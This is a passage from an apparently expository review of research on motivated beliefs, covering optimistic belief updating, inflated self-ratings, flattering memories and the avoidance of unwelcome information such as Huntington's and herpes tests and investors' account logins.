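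Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, objected that the average rate in these experiments was close to 30 per cent on a scale from 0 to 100, which left people more room to move down than up. Burton's group had also left a fourth experiment, with 200 people, out of the combined results. When Garrett and Sharot included it, the four supplementary analyses gave p-values (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect) of 0.06, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.001. Garrett and Sharot count the first three as failures to find a bias, but results so close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05 are weak evidence that there was none.

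They also ran their own experiment, in which 100 people estimated their chances of doing things like buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. The range of answers was the same as in the original task. In the main analysis, people revised their estimates equally far whether the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate. Two other methods of analysis showed larger revisions when it was higher, and another showed larger revisions when it was lower. Burton's complaint about the methods of analysis seems fair, since the same data produced three different results. A quarter of the neutral news items would also have changed their label if the experimenters had sorted them by people's estimates of the typical rate, though Garrett and Sharot had earlier described such cases as few.

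Both sides agree that the task gives false results when the figures are badly chosen. The neutral experiment on the balanced scale is some evidence that this did not cause the gap in the original task, since the main analysis found no gap when nobody had a preference. The evidence is not strong, because the experiment was not registered in advance and a single sample of 100 people could miss a small effect. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* pointed out that the uncertainty extends to the brain scans, since they measure responses to news that the experimenters may have sorted wrongly.

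### Separating good news, bad news and slowness

Economists avoid several of these problems by fixing the strength of the news. In a typical experiment, people take an intelligence test and say how likely it is that they scored in the top half. They then receive a signal, such as "you are in the top half", which they know is right 75 per cent of the time. A good signal has a likelihood ratio of 75/25, or 3, and a bad one has a ratio of 1/3. People don't have to compare themselves with an average person, and researchers can't mislabel good news as bad or bad news as good.

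The usual analysis takes logarithms of the odds, so that Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds + β₁ × G × log 3 − β₀ × B × log 3 + error

G is 1 after a good signal and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 after a bad signal and 0 otherwise. The experimenters know everything in the equation except the three weights, which they estimate from people's answers. The weight δ measures how much of their earlier belief people keep, β₁ how strongly they respond to good news, and β₀ how strongly they respond to bad news. All three weights are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule.

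If β₁ and β₀ are both below 1, people underreact to all news, which researchers call conservatism. If β₁ is larger than β₀, they update asymmetrically in favour of good news. The two can occur together or separately, as the following examples show for a person who starts at 50 per cent and keeps all of her earlier belief:

| Weights on good and bad news | After a good signal | After a bad signal | After one of each |
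|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (Bayes' rule) | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.6 and 0.6 (underreaction only) | 66% | 34% | 50% |
| 1.2 and 0.8 (asymmetry only) | 79% | 29% | 61% |
| 0.8 and 0.4 (both) | 71% | 39% | 61% |

Someone who barely changes her mind after bad news may be protecting her self-image, or she may respond slowly to any news. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving her one good and one bad signal of equal strength. She will end up more confident than she began only if she responds more strongly to the good one.

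If δ, the weight people give their prior belief, is below 1, their estimates drift towards 50 per cent whatever news they hear. A woman who starts at 90 per cent would then seem to take bad news more seriously than good.

### Experiments with conflicting results

In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), Möbius, Niederle and colleagues used this method with 656 undergraduates. The students gave substantially more weight to good signals than to bad ones and too little weight to signals overall. To test whether self-image was responsible, the economists also asked some of the students to judge a robot's performance, which did not reflect on them. Both biases were much weaker in that task. Eil and Rao (2011) also found that people responded more to good news than to bad when the news was about their intelligence or looks.

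Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, found a very different result with 326 people at New York University. They judged the probability of four events. Two depended on dice, one was having guessed a past day's temperature correctly, and one was having scored in the top 15 per cent on a quiz of mathematics and English. For each event, people drew a token that gave them an even chance of being able to win 80 dollars if the event had happened. They then received three signals, each of which was right two-thirds of the time. Coutts compared the cases where people had something to hope for, either the money or a good quiz result, with the cases where they had neither.

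| | Weight on signals that the event happened | Weight on signals that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Something to hope for | 0.594 | 0.782 |
| Nothing to hope for | 0.576 | 0.812 |

With these weights, someone who starts at 50 per cent and hopes that the event happened moves up to 60 per cent after a good signal and down to 37 after a bad one. Bayes' rule requires 67 and 33. People underreacted to both kinds of signal and gave more weight to bad news, but they did the same when the news was neither good nor bad, so the difference doesn't by itself show that people are pessimists.

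Coutts suggests that the asymmetry came partly from a kind of confirmation bias. The events were unlikely, so 63 per cent of the signals were negative, and people who received mostly negative signals gave those signals more weight. The same bias could look like optimism in a test of whether people are in the top half, because good signals fit the earlier beliefs of someone who already thinks she is cleverer than most, and bad signals do not. Such tests therefore need a control about which people hold similar earlier beliefs. A robot may not be a perfect control, because people start with different beliefs about its performance than about their own, and hold them for different reasons.

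Economists usually drop answers that move in the wrong direction, such as a rise in confidence after bad news, and this may affect the results. Coutts dropped 4.8 per cent of answers for this reason, and Möbius and colleagues about 10 per cent. Most of these answers are probably mistakes, but some could be the most extreme cases of wishful thinking, in which a person hears that he did badly and becomes surer that he did well.

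Studies of beliefs about oneself have produced mixed results. Of those reviewed in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation* (Kozakiewicz, 2024), four found that people gave more weight to good news, three found no asymmetry, and two, by Coutts and by Ertac (2011), found that they gave more weight to bad news.

Kozakiewicz's experiment tried to make the news more painful or more pleasant. People took a test of 29 logic questions and estimated their chances of falling into each of ten ranks. They then saw the number on a ball drawn from one of two boxes, each equally likely to be chosen. Box 1 held ten balls numbered 1 to 10, and Box 2 held ten balls that all showed the person's true rank. People then estimated how likely it was that their ball had come from Box 2.

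Suppose that a woman thought before seeing the ball that she had a probability *p* of holding the rank it shows. Box 1 produces that number one time in ten, and Box 2 produces it only if it is her rank. By Bayes' rule, her trust in the number should be

p / (p + 0.1)

Someone who gives herself a 20 per cent chance of being in rank 2 and the same chance of being in rank 7 should trust a reported 2 and a reported 7 equally, at 67 per cent. But people who think well of themselves will give themselves a higher chance of being in the best ranks, so they will have good reason to trust flattering numbers more.

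To test for optimistic priors, Kozakiewicz had other people take the same test and say what they *would* think if they saw each number. Their answers did not depend on whether the number was flattering. People who actually saw a number rated the three best numbers 10 points more likely to be informative than the rest. Comparing the two groups also gave a difference of about 10 points, so optimistic priors cannot easily explain the result. People may answer hypothetical questions less carefully, but both groups followed Bayes' rule equally closely, which suggests that those who only imagined the numbers took the task seriously.

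### When the wish is for money

Self-image is hard to assign at random, so some economists give people a financial reason to want one outcome. The results suggest that any effect is smaller, or at least less regular, than for news about the self. Barron (2021) paid people if a ball came from one of two urns and varied their starting beliefs. Participants updated roughly as Bayes' rule predicts, with no significant difference between good and bad news. Kozakiewicz suggests that the pleasure of expecting a small payment is too weak to bias people much.

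Zhongheng Qiao describes several other results in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*. Mayraz (2011) found that randomly assigned stakes shifted beliefs towards the profitable outcome, and did so more when people were more uncertain. But in Charness and Dave (2017), people who preferred one outcome came closer to Bayes' rule overall. Engelmann and others (2024) found wishful thinking when people faced a loss but not when they stood to gain. That last result would fit the life-event experiments, where the bias is clearer for misfortunes.

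Qiao's own experiment tested whether the effect of a wish depends on how people handle competing explanations. Two carts each held an urn X and an urn Y. A computer picked a cart and, separately, picked X or Y. People saw a coloured ball and estimated how likely it was that the urn was X. In one block of tasks they earned the same whichever urn it was, and in the other they earned more if it was X.

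An example with invented numbers shows why this might matter. Suppose that the carts and the urns are equally likely. In cart A, 70 per cent of the balls in urn X are purple, and 30 per cent of those in urn Y. In cart B, the figures are 40 per cent for X and 62 per cent for Y. A purple ball is therefore evidence for X if it came from cart A and for Y if it came from cart B. A Bayesian weighs both possibilities and puts the probability of X at 54 per cent. Another person might consider only the cart that explains the ball better. Cart B produces purple balls slightly more often (51 per cent of the time, against 50 for cart A), so he ignores cart A and puts the probability of X at 39 per cent.

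Now suppose both of them want X, and the wish makes every piece of evidence for X seem 1.1 times as strong as it is. The Bayesian's estimate rises only from 54 to 57 per cent. The other person's jumps from 39 to 72 per cent, because the wish is enough to make cart A seem the better explanation and he switches to it.

Qiao classified people by their answers when they had nothing to gain. More than 60 per cent were closest to the Bayesian method, about 17 per cent relied on the best-fitting explanation, and the rest hardly changed their beliefs. Paying more for X raised the reported probability of X by 1.7 points overall. The rise was 0.5 points among the Bayesians and 8.4 among people who relied on the best-fitting explanation, who therefore account for most of the overall effect.

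The experiment does not fully confirm this explanation. If switching between explanations causes the jumps, the effect should be largest when the two carts fit almost equally well. The results were in that direction but not statistically significant. The share of people who rely on the best fit is also uncertain. When Qiao allowed some types of people to answer more erratically than others, about a third of the participants counted as doing so, though they still responded to the payment more than the Bayesians did.

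### What might explain the disagreement

Self-relevance explains part of the pattern. Several experiments have varied how much a result reflects on the person while keeping the rest of the task similar. Drobner and Goerg (2024) had people take an intelligence test and state their beliefs about how well they had done. Some then read that such tests predict intelligence and later success, while others read that they are a poor measure of intelligence. Everybody then received signals about their score. According to Kozakiewicz, the results agree with her own, in that people favoured good news when they had more reason to care about it. The design is a good one because the articles were assigned at random after people had formed their beliefs about their scores. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2021), in *Protecting the Ego*, found that people responded less to bad news about themselves when it came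 in a less noticeable form, such as a grey sign instead of an explicit message. They did not find this for information unrelated to the self.

But self-relevance cannot be the whole explanation, because Ertac and the three studies that found no asymmetry also gave people news about themselves. Some of the difference may come from when people expect to learn the truth. Drobner (2022) found optimistic updating when people did not expect to learn their results soon, and no asymmetry when they expected to learn them immediately. This is hard to explain by priors, since the timing of the answer doesn't affect what the answer is. It makes sense if hope is pleasant and disappointment is painful, because a person who is about to learn the truth has little time to enjoy a false belief and will soon be disappointed. Kozakiewicz made people wait a week for their scores for this reason. The original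 life-event task asked about risks over a lifetime, so most participants would have had to wait many years to learn the truth.

Studies disagree on whether wishes have more influence when the evidence is ambiguous. Engelmann's group found more wishful thinking with more ambiguous evidence. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) found the opposite with feedback about the self. Asymmetric updating was strongest when people knew exactly how accurate the feedback was, and absent when the accuracy was ambiguous. The two experiments may have varied different kinds of ambiguity. People can see what they hope for in a signal that is hard to make out, but they may ignore a clear signal of unknown reliability, whether it is good or bad.

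The question experimenters ask may matter as much as the evidence. Bolte and Fan (2024) found that people judged favourable reports about themselves more likely to contain independent information than otherwise identical unfavourable ones, but their beliefs about their own scores showed no significant asymmetry. Avtar and Ballyk (2026) asked people which of two sources had sent a message about themselves, and the answers leaned towards whichever source made the message more flattering. Kozakiewicz's question about the two boxes and Thaler's about true and false news also concern the source. Wishes seem to affect people's judgements of where news came from more reliably than their final beliefs. This could be because people want to be consistent with beliefs they have already stated, as Kozakiewicz suggests, or because they can more easily misjudge a source without noticing.

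Finally, some experiments may have been too small to detect the effect. Coutts found no significant difference between people with and without something to hope for. The extra weight given to good news over bad was 0.047 greater among people with something to hope for, but the reported p-value of 0.55 implies a margin of error of about 0.15 either way, so the true difference could be as high as 0.2. For someone who starts at 50 per cent, a difference of 0.2 would leave her belief about 1.7 points too high after either good or bad news.

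Qiao's overall effect also happens to be 1.7 points, so the two results are compatible even though only one is statistically significant. Kozakiewicz's 10 points would be far too large to fit Coutts's data, unless people care much more about news of their rank in an intelligence test than about 80 dollars. A small average can also hide large errors by a few people if most of the effect comes from a minority, as in Qiao's experiment.

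## Flattering memories and inflated self-ratings

Small errors in how people respond to news could add up over a lifetime, and most people do end up with a good opinion of themselves. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites two surveys from 1977 in which most managers and most college professors rated their work above average, a pattern psychologists call the better-than-average effect. It looks like vanity, since only half of a group can be in its top half.

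### When most people can reasonably think themselves better than most

Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argued that perfect Bayesians could give the same answers. Suppose that half of all drivers are good and never crash, while the other half are poor and have a 40 per cent chance of crashing in their first ten years. Drivers do not know at first which kind they are. Of every 100 drivers, 20 crash and learn that they are poor. The 80 who have not crashed consist of 50 good drivers and 30 poor ones, so each should put the chance of being good at 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. Four drivers in five therefore conclude, by sound reasoning, that they are probably in the better half.

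The same argument predicts the opposite result for hard tasks. If the better half of a group passes a difficult test 40 per cent of the time and the other half never passes, 80 per cent of people will fail, and each of them should conclude that they have a 37.5 per cent chance of being in the better half. People do tend to rate themselves below average at difficult tasks. Vanity alone would not predict this, although people may also care less about skills that hardly anyone has.

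Benoît and Dubra show that the surveys are compatible with rational beliefs, but not that the respondents were rational. To test that, a researcher needs to know how confident people are as well as which half they place themselves in. In a rational population, people's stated probabilities of being in the top half must average 50 per cent. The drivers meet this condition, because 80 per cent of them say 62.5 per cent and the rest say 0. The condition also means that no more than about 56 per cent of rational drivers could put their chance at 90 per cent or higher. If 70 per cent did so, the average would be at least 63 per cent, and some of them would have to be overconfident.

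Experimenters can measure how confident people are by offering a choice of bets. A person can bet that she is in the top half on a quiz, or take a machine's 60 per cent chance of winning the same prize. If people are rational and care only about the money, at most 83 per cent should prefer to bet on themselves. Experiments designed to meet Benoît and Dubra's objection have found more confidence than a group of such people could show. But some people may enjoy betting on themselves, and would do so even with an accurate view of their chances.

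Burks and others (2013) tested three explanations of overconfidence. Chew, Huang and Zhao (2018) write in *Motivated False Memory* that the results counted against Bayesian updating and concern for one's self-image, and supported the idea that people are trying to impress others. If that is right, some inflated self-ratings are closer to boasting than to motivated reasoning.

The drivers' calculation also depends on whether they remember their crashes. Suppose that 5 of the 20 who crashed forget about it. Now 85 drivers recall no crash, and if each of them still reports a 62.5 per cent chance of being good, the average across all the drivers rises to 53 per cent. The group is now overconfident because these 85 drivers, though they apply Bayes' rule correctly to what they remember, overlook the chance that they have forgotten a crash.

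### Bad news that fades

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, tested whether people forget bad news about themselves, as Bénabou and Tirole's theory of confidence requires. Participants solved ten puzzles of a kind often used to measure intelligence. A computer grouped each participant with nine people who had taken the test earlier, and participants estimated how likely they were to rank in the upper half of their group. The computer then picked three of the nine at random and told participants whether they had ranked above or below each one. Participants had to repeat this news on the next screen, so they could hardly have missed it.

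Someone who thought every rank equally likely should raise her estimated chance of being in the upper half from 50 to 74 per cent if she beat two of the three, and lower it to 26 per cent if she beat only one. Because the three were chosen at random, people of equal ability received different feedback. Someone in fifth place, for example, had about a 60 per cent chance of beating at least two of them and a 40 per cent chance of hearing mostly bad news.

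Zimmermann asked some participants for their beliefs again on the same day and others a month later. Those asked on the same day had adjusted their beliefs in the right direction after both good and bad news, with little sign of favouring good news. Among those asked a month later, people who had received good news were still more confident than at the start, but people who had received bad news had returned to roughly their initial confidence. A bias can therefore appear later in people who updated evenly at first. Most experiments on asymmetric updating measure beliefs immediately and would not detect it.

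Another group came back after a month and earned money for recalling the feedback correctly. They had more trouble recalling bad feedback than good feedback. Wishes could explain this, but so could guessing. People who have forgotten the feedback have to guess, and those who think they are clever will guess that it was good. They will be right more often when it was good, so memory for good news will seem better even if both kinds fade equally. But guessing does not explain why people also seemed to suppress their memories of the intelligence test more generally, or why beliefs held up after good news, since people who had forgotten good news should also have drifted back to their earlier views.

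### Forgetting, not retrieving and not reporting

A person who fails to mention bad feedback may have lost the memory, may not have looked for it, or may remember it perfectly well and prefer not to say so. These possibilities lead to different predictions about payment:

| What has happened | A larger reward when people are asked | Warning people a month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting: the memory is gone | Makes no difference | May help, if people take care to keep the memory |
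| Not retrieving: the memory is there but the person does not bring it to mind | Improves recall | May help, if people keep the memory fresh |
| Not reporting: the person remembers and says something else | Improves answers | Makes little difference if the reward is the same |

In one version of his experiment, Zimmermann told people straight after the feedback that in a month they would estimate their rank and that their earnings would depend on accuracy. Bad news then had a clearly larger effect on their later beliefs than on those of unwarned people, who also earned more for accurate beliefs. If the unwarned people had only been hiding what they knew, the warning should have changed little.

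In another version, people had no warning but could earn much more for recalling the feedback correctly. They recalled it better, which they could not have done if they had lost the memory. A failure to retrieve the memory best explains the two results together, though they do not rule out some forgetting. The large reward may also have overcome some people's reluctance to admit a poor result. Zimmermann concludes that feedback is unlikely to correct flattering beliefs for long, but his results suggest that its effect lasts longer when people know they will need the feedback.

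Maier and Quint (2025), in *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections*, offer a possible reason why effort matters. People tend to recall things that resemble whatever is in front of them, and they also tend to recall good things. In the model, someone who makes little effort relies on intuition, which makes it easier for these tendencies to reinforce each other. For instance, a reminder of one success may bring other successes to mind. With more effort, the tendencies may instead offset each other.

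### Recalling one's own selfishness

Five experiments published in 2020, with 3,190 people in all, tested whether people also remember their own choices too favourably, since a selfish act is chosen in a way that a low test score is not. Participants divided money between themselves and a stranger five times. In the first two experiments, they then took a test of numerical skill for about five minutes and were unexpectedly asked how much they had given away on average. They earned an extra five Swiss francs if their answer was within 10 per cent of the truth.

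In most of the experiments, the researchers asked people beforehand what a fair division would be. People who gave less than they thought fair remembered giving more than they had, by 0.54 standard deviations in one laboratory experiment and 0.30 in a larger online experiment. People who met their own standard remembered accurately.

If people with hazy memories were just assuming that they had done what they usually think right, those who gave *more* than they thought fair would have remembered giving less, and they did not. The amount given does not explain the result either, because people who gave little and thought that fair showed no reliable error.

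The last pair of experiments tried to remove the wish to think well of oneself. One group chose freely, while each person in a second group had to make the same choices as someone in the first and was told they were not responsible for them. Free choosers who fell short of their standard overstated their generosity by 0.42 standard deviations. People who had to copy those choices overstated it by 0.11, which could be due to chance.

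However, people who had to make choices below their own standard still remembered them as better than they were, by 0.28. The inflation came entirely from the 79 who felt partly responsible anyway, while the 138 who felt no responsibility remembered accurately. This fits a motivated account, but the researchers could not assign people to feel responsible, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

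Some participants may have remembered their choices and claimed to be kinder than they were. This would have cost them money, since the researchers knew the true figures, and in one experiment every percentage point of error reduced the bonus. Nobody else would see the answer. But the sums were small, and some people may be willing to lose a few francs to avoid writing down that they were mean.

### Remembering successes that never happened

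People can also acquire good memories that are false. Chew and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2020, gave an intelligence test to people in Singapore and Beijing and invited them back some months later. The 1,143 whose results counted saw six puzzles with the correct answers. Four came from the test and two were new. They could say that they had solved a puzzle, that they had got it wrong, that they had never seen it, or that they did not remember. In Singapore, a correct memory earned a dollar, a false one cost a dollar, and "I don't remember" earned nothing. The Singapore results were as follows, with a range across the puzzles:

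| What had really happened | Said they had solved it | Said they had got it wrong | Said they had not seen it or did not remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved it | about 63–67% | 5–6% | 27–31% |
| Got it wrong | 23–33% | about 18–36% | 41–50% |
| Never saw it | 56–63% | 4–5% | about 32–40% |

The results in Beijing showed the same pattern. Most people who had never seen a puzzle claimed to have solved it, and hardly anyone claimed to have failed it.

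This is weaker evidence of flattering memory than it looks, because the participants were very good at the test. They solved about 56 of its 60 puzzles on average, or 93 per cent, so someone who mistakes a new puzzle for an old one should assume she probably solved it. Among people who falsely remembered the two new puzzles, 93 per cent said they had solved the one and 92 per cent the other, almost exactly the average success rate. Chew and colleagues instead compared these figures with success on the four old puzzles, which ranged from 59 to 87 per cent, and so found an excess of flattering answers.

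The same assumption could lead people to remember failures as successes. Even the fact that people forgot more of the puzzles they failed might have an ordinary explanation, since someone who chose a wrong answer may not recognise the correct one.

Chew and colleagues' best reply is that people who gave too much weight to the present had more false memories. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory, this trait is what makes confidence useful. A habit of assuming success would not obviously produce that link. But the link did not appear reliably for every puzzle, and people who favour the present may also answer more carelessly.

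Bénabou and Tirole's theory implies that forgetting bad results should be linked to the same trait, but Chew and colleagues found no such link. They suggest that inventing good memories makes forgetting useless. If a person always invents a success when nothing has happened, she will remember nothing only when something bad has happened, so having no memory is as discouraging as the bad memory itself.

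### Memory for unwelcome arguments

Memory for facts and arguments seems to be much less flattering than memory for one's own results. The meta-analysis by Eagly and others (1999), which found only a small advantage for welcome information, mostly pooled studies of how people remember material that agrees or disagrees with their attitudes. The group's follow-up summary, *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?*, reports experiments in which people studied unwelcome arguments carefully and remembered them fairly well. In experiments with messages about abortion and about gay people in the armed forces, people remembered both sides equally well, whether tested soon afterwards or two weeks later. Activists did no worse than others.

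Recent work supports this. Hutmacher and colleagues cite a 2022 study suggesting that selective recall often plays no prominent part in how people handle political and social questions. Little and Nunnari (2025) gave Americans reasons for and against real ballot proposals and found that they remembered the reasons that suited their party's position no better than the others.

One possible explanation is that people remember unwelcome arguments in order to rebut them, whereas someone who ranked eighth out of ten has no argument to rebut and can only be helped by forgetting the result. But *Motivated Memory in Economics* points out that studies of motivated memory test for the wish and for selective recall together. A finding of no bias may therefore only mean that the wish was missing, as in Thaler's experiments. People who read about a ballot proposal may not care enough about it to remember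 selectively.

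## When people avoid information they do not want

Information avoidance means declining information that bears on one's interests and is available with little or no expense or effort. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, set two conditions for it. The person must know that the information exists, and must either have free access to it or be someone who would refuse it even if it were free. A woman who skips a 300-dollar blood test may dread the result or may only be saving money. If she would also skip a free test, she is avoiding the result. A man who doesn't read his phone contract usually doesn't meet the second condition, because he would be happy to know what it says if he didn't have to read it.

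### Why refusing free information is telling

The outdoor concert example shows why economists find this behaviour puzzling. With an even chance of rain, the organiser's best choice was to hire the tent, which gave her 4 on average. A perfect forecast would raise her average to 5, because she could skip the tent if the forecast was dry and get 10, and hire it if the forecast was wet and get 0.

A poor forecast would help her less, but it could not hurt her, because she could hire the tent whatever it said. The general rule is

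E[ max E(u | message) ] ≥ max E(u)

where u is the satisfaction that a choice brings and "max" means making the best choice available. On the left, the person chooses after each message. On the right, she makes one choice without any message. Anyone who can choose after each message can also make the same choice after all of them, so the left side is never smaller. Someone who cares only about outcomes therefore never loses by free information, and has no reason to pay to avoid it. If people do pay, one explanation is belief-based utility.

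Caring about beliefs does not fully explain why people avoid information. Suppose a woman puts her chance of being healthy at 50 per cent and follows Bayes' rule. She cannot expect a test to make her gloomier on average, since it is as likely to raise that figure to 100 as to lower it to 0. If her comfort rose in step with the probability, she would be indifferent to the test. She would want to avoid it only if she lost more comfort from bad news than she gained from good news. For example, if certain health feels like 10 to her, certain illness like 0 and even odds like 7, the test lowers her comfort by 2 on average. Golman and colleagues point out that this assumption predicts much more avoidance than researchers observe. The other possibility is that her belief is wrong before the test. As in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, she may simply believe that she is healthy, and a test would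 end that belief.

### Other reasons not to know

The argument also assumes that the information is free, that other people will not react to her having it, and that she can ignore it.

Other people often react to what a person knows. A union leader who polls the members may learn they would accept management's first offer, and then bargain less convincingly. The law may punish people only for dangers they knew about or should have known about. Insurers may ask about test results.

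Information can also be hard to ignore. Huck, Szech and Wenner (2015), whose experiment Golman and colleagues describe, gave people tedious tasks and told them that half would earn one euro per task and half ten cents. When people could choose whether to learn their rate before starting, 31.6 per cent declined. These people worked as well as those who knew they had the high rate, and better than those who knew they had the low one. Some said afterwards that they had feared losing their motivation. This resembles Bénabou and Tirole's account, in which a belief is valuable because it keeps a person working.

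People may also avoid news because they fear they would act badly on it, as when an investor expects to sell in a panic. Woolley and Risen (2015) asked people to imagine being offered a slice of cake, and 62.7 per cent did not want to know how many calories it had. The experimenters then gave everyone a figure, and a high one put people off the cake whether or not they had wanted to see it. Someone who wants to eat the cake and knows the number would stop her has a reason to avoid the number even if the belief itself would not distress her. An experiment on belief-based utility has to rule out all these other reasons for avoiding information.

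### Medical tests

Huntington disease is an incurable hereditary brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. The child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the mutation, and everyone who carries it eventually becomes ill. A blood test can show whether a person has the mutation. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) reports on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada, none of whom had taken the test when they joined the study. Over ten years about 7 per cent took it, and only 5 per cent did so before showing any signs of the disease.

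Cost does not seem to explain the low rate of testing. The laboratory charged 200 to 300 dollars, and consultations might have doubled that. In Canada, where people at risk had less to fear from insurers, 7 per cent took the test before any signs appeared, compared with 5 per cent in the United States. When the researchers asked people why they had not taken it, 20 per cent called the expense an important reason and 60 per cent said they preferred to live with uncertainty.

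A test result would have helped untested people plan. People who knew they had the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not. Untested people retired, divorced and rearranged their finances at about the same rate as people who knew they were free of it. They also underestimated their risk. Examiners looked for signs of the disease but did not tell participants what they found. Untested people whom the examiner was more than 99 per cent confident had the disease put their own risk of carrying the mutation at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them saw no chance that they carried it.

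Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's theory. An untested person can believe that she is healthy and look forward to a healthy life, but if she is wrong she will have made the wrong plans. As long as she lives as if healthy,

value of the test = p × (Ω − δ) − C

Here p is her true risk, Ω is the harm from making a healthy person's plans when she is ill, δ is the weight she gives to anticipation, and C is the cost of the test. Suppose a healthy life with the right plans is worth 1, the wrong plans reduce that by 0.5, and her risk is 50 per cent. Before subtracting C, the test is worth 0.25 to her if δ is 0. If δ is 0.4, the test is worth only 0.05, and a little inconvenience could put her off. The formula also implies that testing becomes more attractive as the risk rises, and people with clearer signs did test more often. Procrastination could explain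 why few people took the test, but not why they misjudged their risk.

A more serious rival explanation is that the disease itself can reduce people's awareness of their symptoms, which *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* discusses. Oster and colleagues allowed for the possibility that people had not noticed their symptoms. They also argued against confusion as an explanation, because people with mild signs, who were unlikely to be confused, misjudged their risk too, and because confusion would not consistently lower people's estimates. But failing to notice symptoms would lower them. The low rate of testing among people with no symptoms is therefore better evidence of avoidance than the optimism of people who were already ill.

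Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, tried to rule out reasons for refusing a medical test other than not wanting to know the result. They offered students tests for two types of herpes virus: HSV-1, which mostly causes cold sores, and HSV-2, which affects the genitals and frightened the students more. According to KPBS's *Why We Think Ignorance Is Bliss, Even When It Hurts Our Health* (2014), the experimenters drew blood from everyone and had the samples of students who refused the tests poured down the sink in front of them, so a fear of needles was no reason to refuse. Results were confidential, and refusing cost ten dollars.

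The headline result in the published version of *Fantasy and Dread* is that students were three times as likely to avoid the test for HSV-2 as the test for HSV-1. This comes from the students who did the herpes part of the session first, of whom about 5 per cent paid to avoid the HSV-1 test and 16 per cent paid to avoid the HSV-2 test. Among all 194 students, the figures were closer, at 6.7 and 11.9 per cent. For each test, about a quarter of the students gave up ten dollars to have it.

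The students' explanations are also mixed. Of the 25 avoiders who answered a later question, 15 said they would like to know whether they had herpes, even though they had paid not to find out. Of the ten who did not want to know, nine mentioned stress or anxiety, but five worried that other people would find out and four did not want to feel responsible for infecting anyone. The experiment therefore shows that a minority will pay to avoid a result, but comfort may not have been their only reason. In a further survey about two invented diseases, 16 per cent said they would never test for the milder one and 15 per cent said the same of the much more frightening one, so dread evidently does not always increase avoidance.

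A meta-analysis by Offer, Oglanova, Oswald and Hertwig found much larger figures. It combined 92 studies with 564,497 participants from 25 countries, and about a third avoided medical information, according to the Max Planck Society's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* (2025). That third includes people who were only likely to avoid it, and the rates were highest for Alzheimer's and Huntington's, according to Gizmodo. The definition covers any behaviour meant to prevent or delay getting information that is available but possibly unwelcome, including putting off appointments and ignoring leaflets, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. Much of what people avoid under this definition takes time or money, so avoiding it need not meet Golman and colleagues' second condition.

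Feeling overwhelmed, fear of stigma and low trust in the medical system were among the strongest predictors of avoidance. A person who distrusts doctors has reason to value their information less, whatever she hopes to hear. Estimates of how common avoidance is also depend on how it is defined. In a survey by Sullivan, Lansky and Drake (2004), 18 per cent of people at high risk who had taken an HIV test did not return for the result, but only 23 per cent of those said that fear had kept them away. That is about 4 per cent of everyone tested, though some people may not have admitted to being afraid.

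Some people still avoid information when it is free or when they are paid to get it. In Malawi, Thornton (2008) found that 20 per cent of people did not collect their HIV results even when offered money to do so. *Information Avoidance and Medical Screening*, a field experiment in China, found that some people declined a diabetes test that was free and took no effort.

### Investors who stop looking

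Economists can observe avoidance without self-reports by studying when investors check their accounts. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, propose that news hurts or pleases people more when they pay attention to it. An investor who hears that the market has fallen already suspects that he has lost money, but seeing the exact loss would hurt more, so they predict that he will look less often after bad news. Login records for retirement accounts fit this prediction, with investors logging in more on days when the market had risen.

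Rising markets may give people other reasons to log in, such as wanting to sell. Sicherman and colleagues (2016) addressed this problem in a much larger study of retirement savers by counting repeated logins on the same weekend, when the market is closed and a second look gives no new information. These logins depended on the market's direction even more than weekday logins did, apparently because people enjoyed looking at their gains again. Selective looking also seems to be a stable personal trait, since investors who did it in 2007 tended to do it in 2008, when conditions were very different.

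The World Economic Forum's *What is the 'ostrich effect'* (2018) describes similar research on everyday finances. The researchers matched logins to online accounts and a phone app with records of income, spending, balances and credit limits. They concluded that the practical benefits and drawbacks of getting the information could not explain when people checked their accounts.

People can avoid information without holding false beliefs. The investor who avoids looking knows that he has probably lost money and just chooses not to dwell on it. His behaviour is good evidence that looking can be unpleasant, but weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than the Huntington study, in which people's estimates of their risk were wrong. Not looking may even keep him from selling in a panic.

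### Not knowing as an excuse

People may also avoid learning how their choices affect others. Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, devised a game for studying this, which appeared in 2007. One player chooses between A and B, and a stranger receives whatever the choice brings. The payments in dollars depend on which of two equally likely situations the players are in:

| | First situation | Second situation |
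|---|---|---|
| A | 6 for the chooser, 1 for the stranger | 6 for the chooser, 5 for the stranger |
| B | 5 for the chooser, 5 for the stranger | 5 for the chooser, 1 for the stranger |

The game runs as follows:

1. The chooser sees that A pays her 6 and B pays her 5, but not what the stranger would get.
2. She can press a button to find out, privately and at no cost, or she can go straight to the choice.
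3. She picks A or B, and both players receive their money.

If she doesn't look, the stranger gets 3 dollars on average whichever option she picks, so she may as well take A and the extra dollar. If she looks and always picks what is best for the stranger, the stranger gets 5 dollars and she averages 5.50. Looking therefore costs a generous person 50 cents on average and gives the stranger 2 dollars more.

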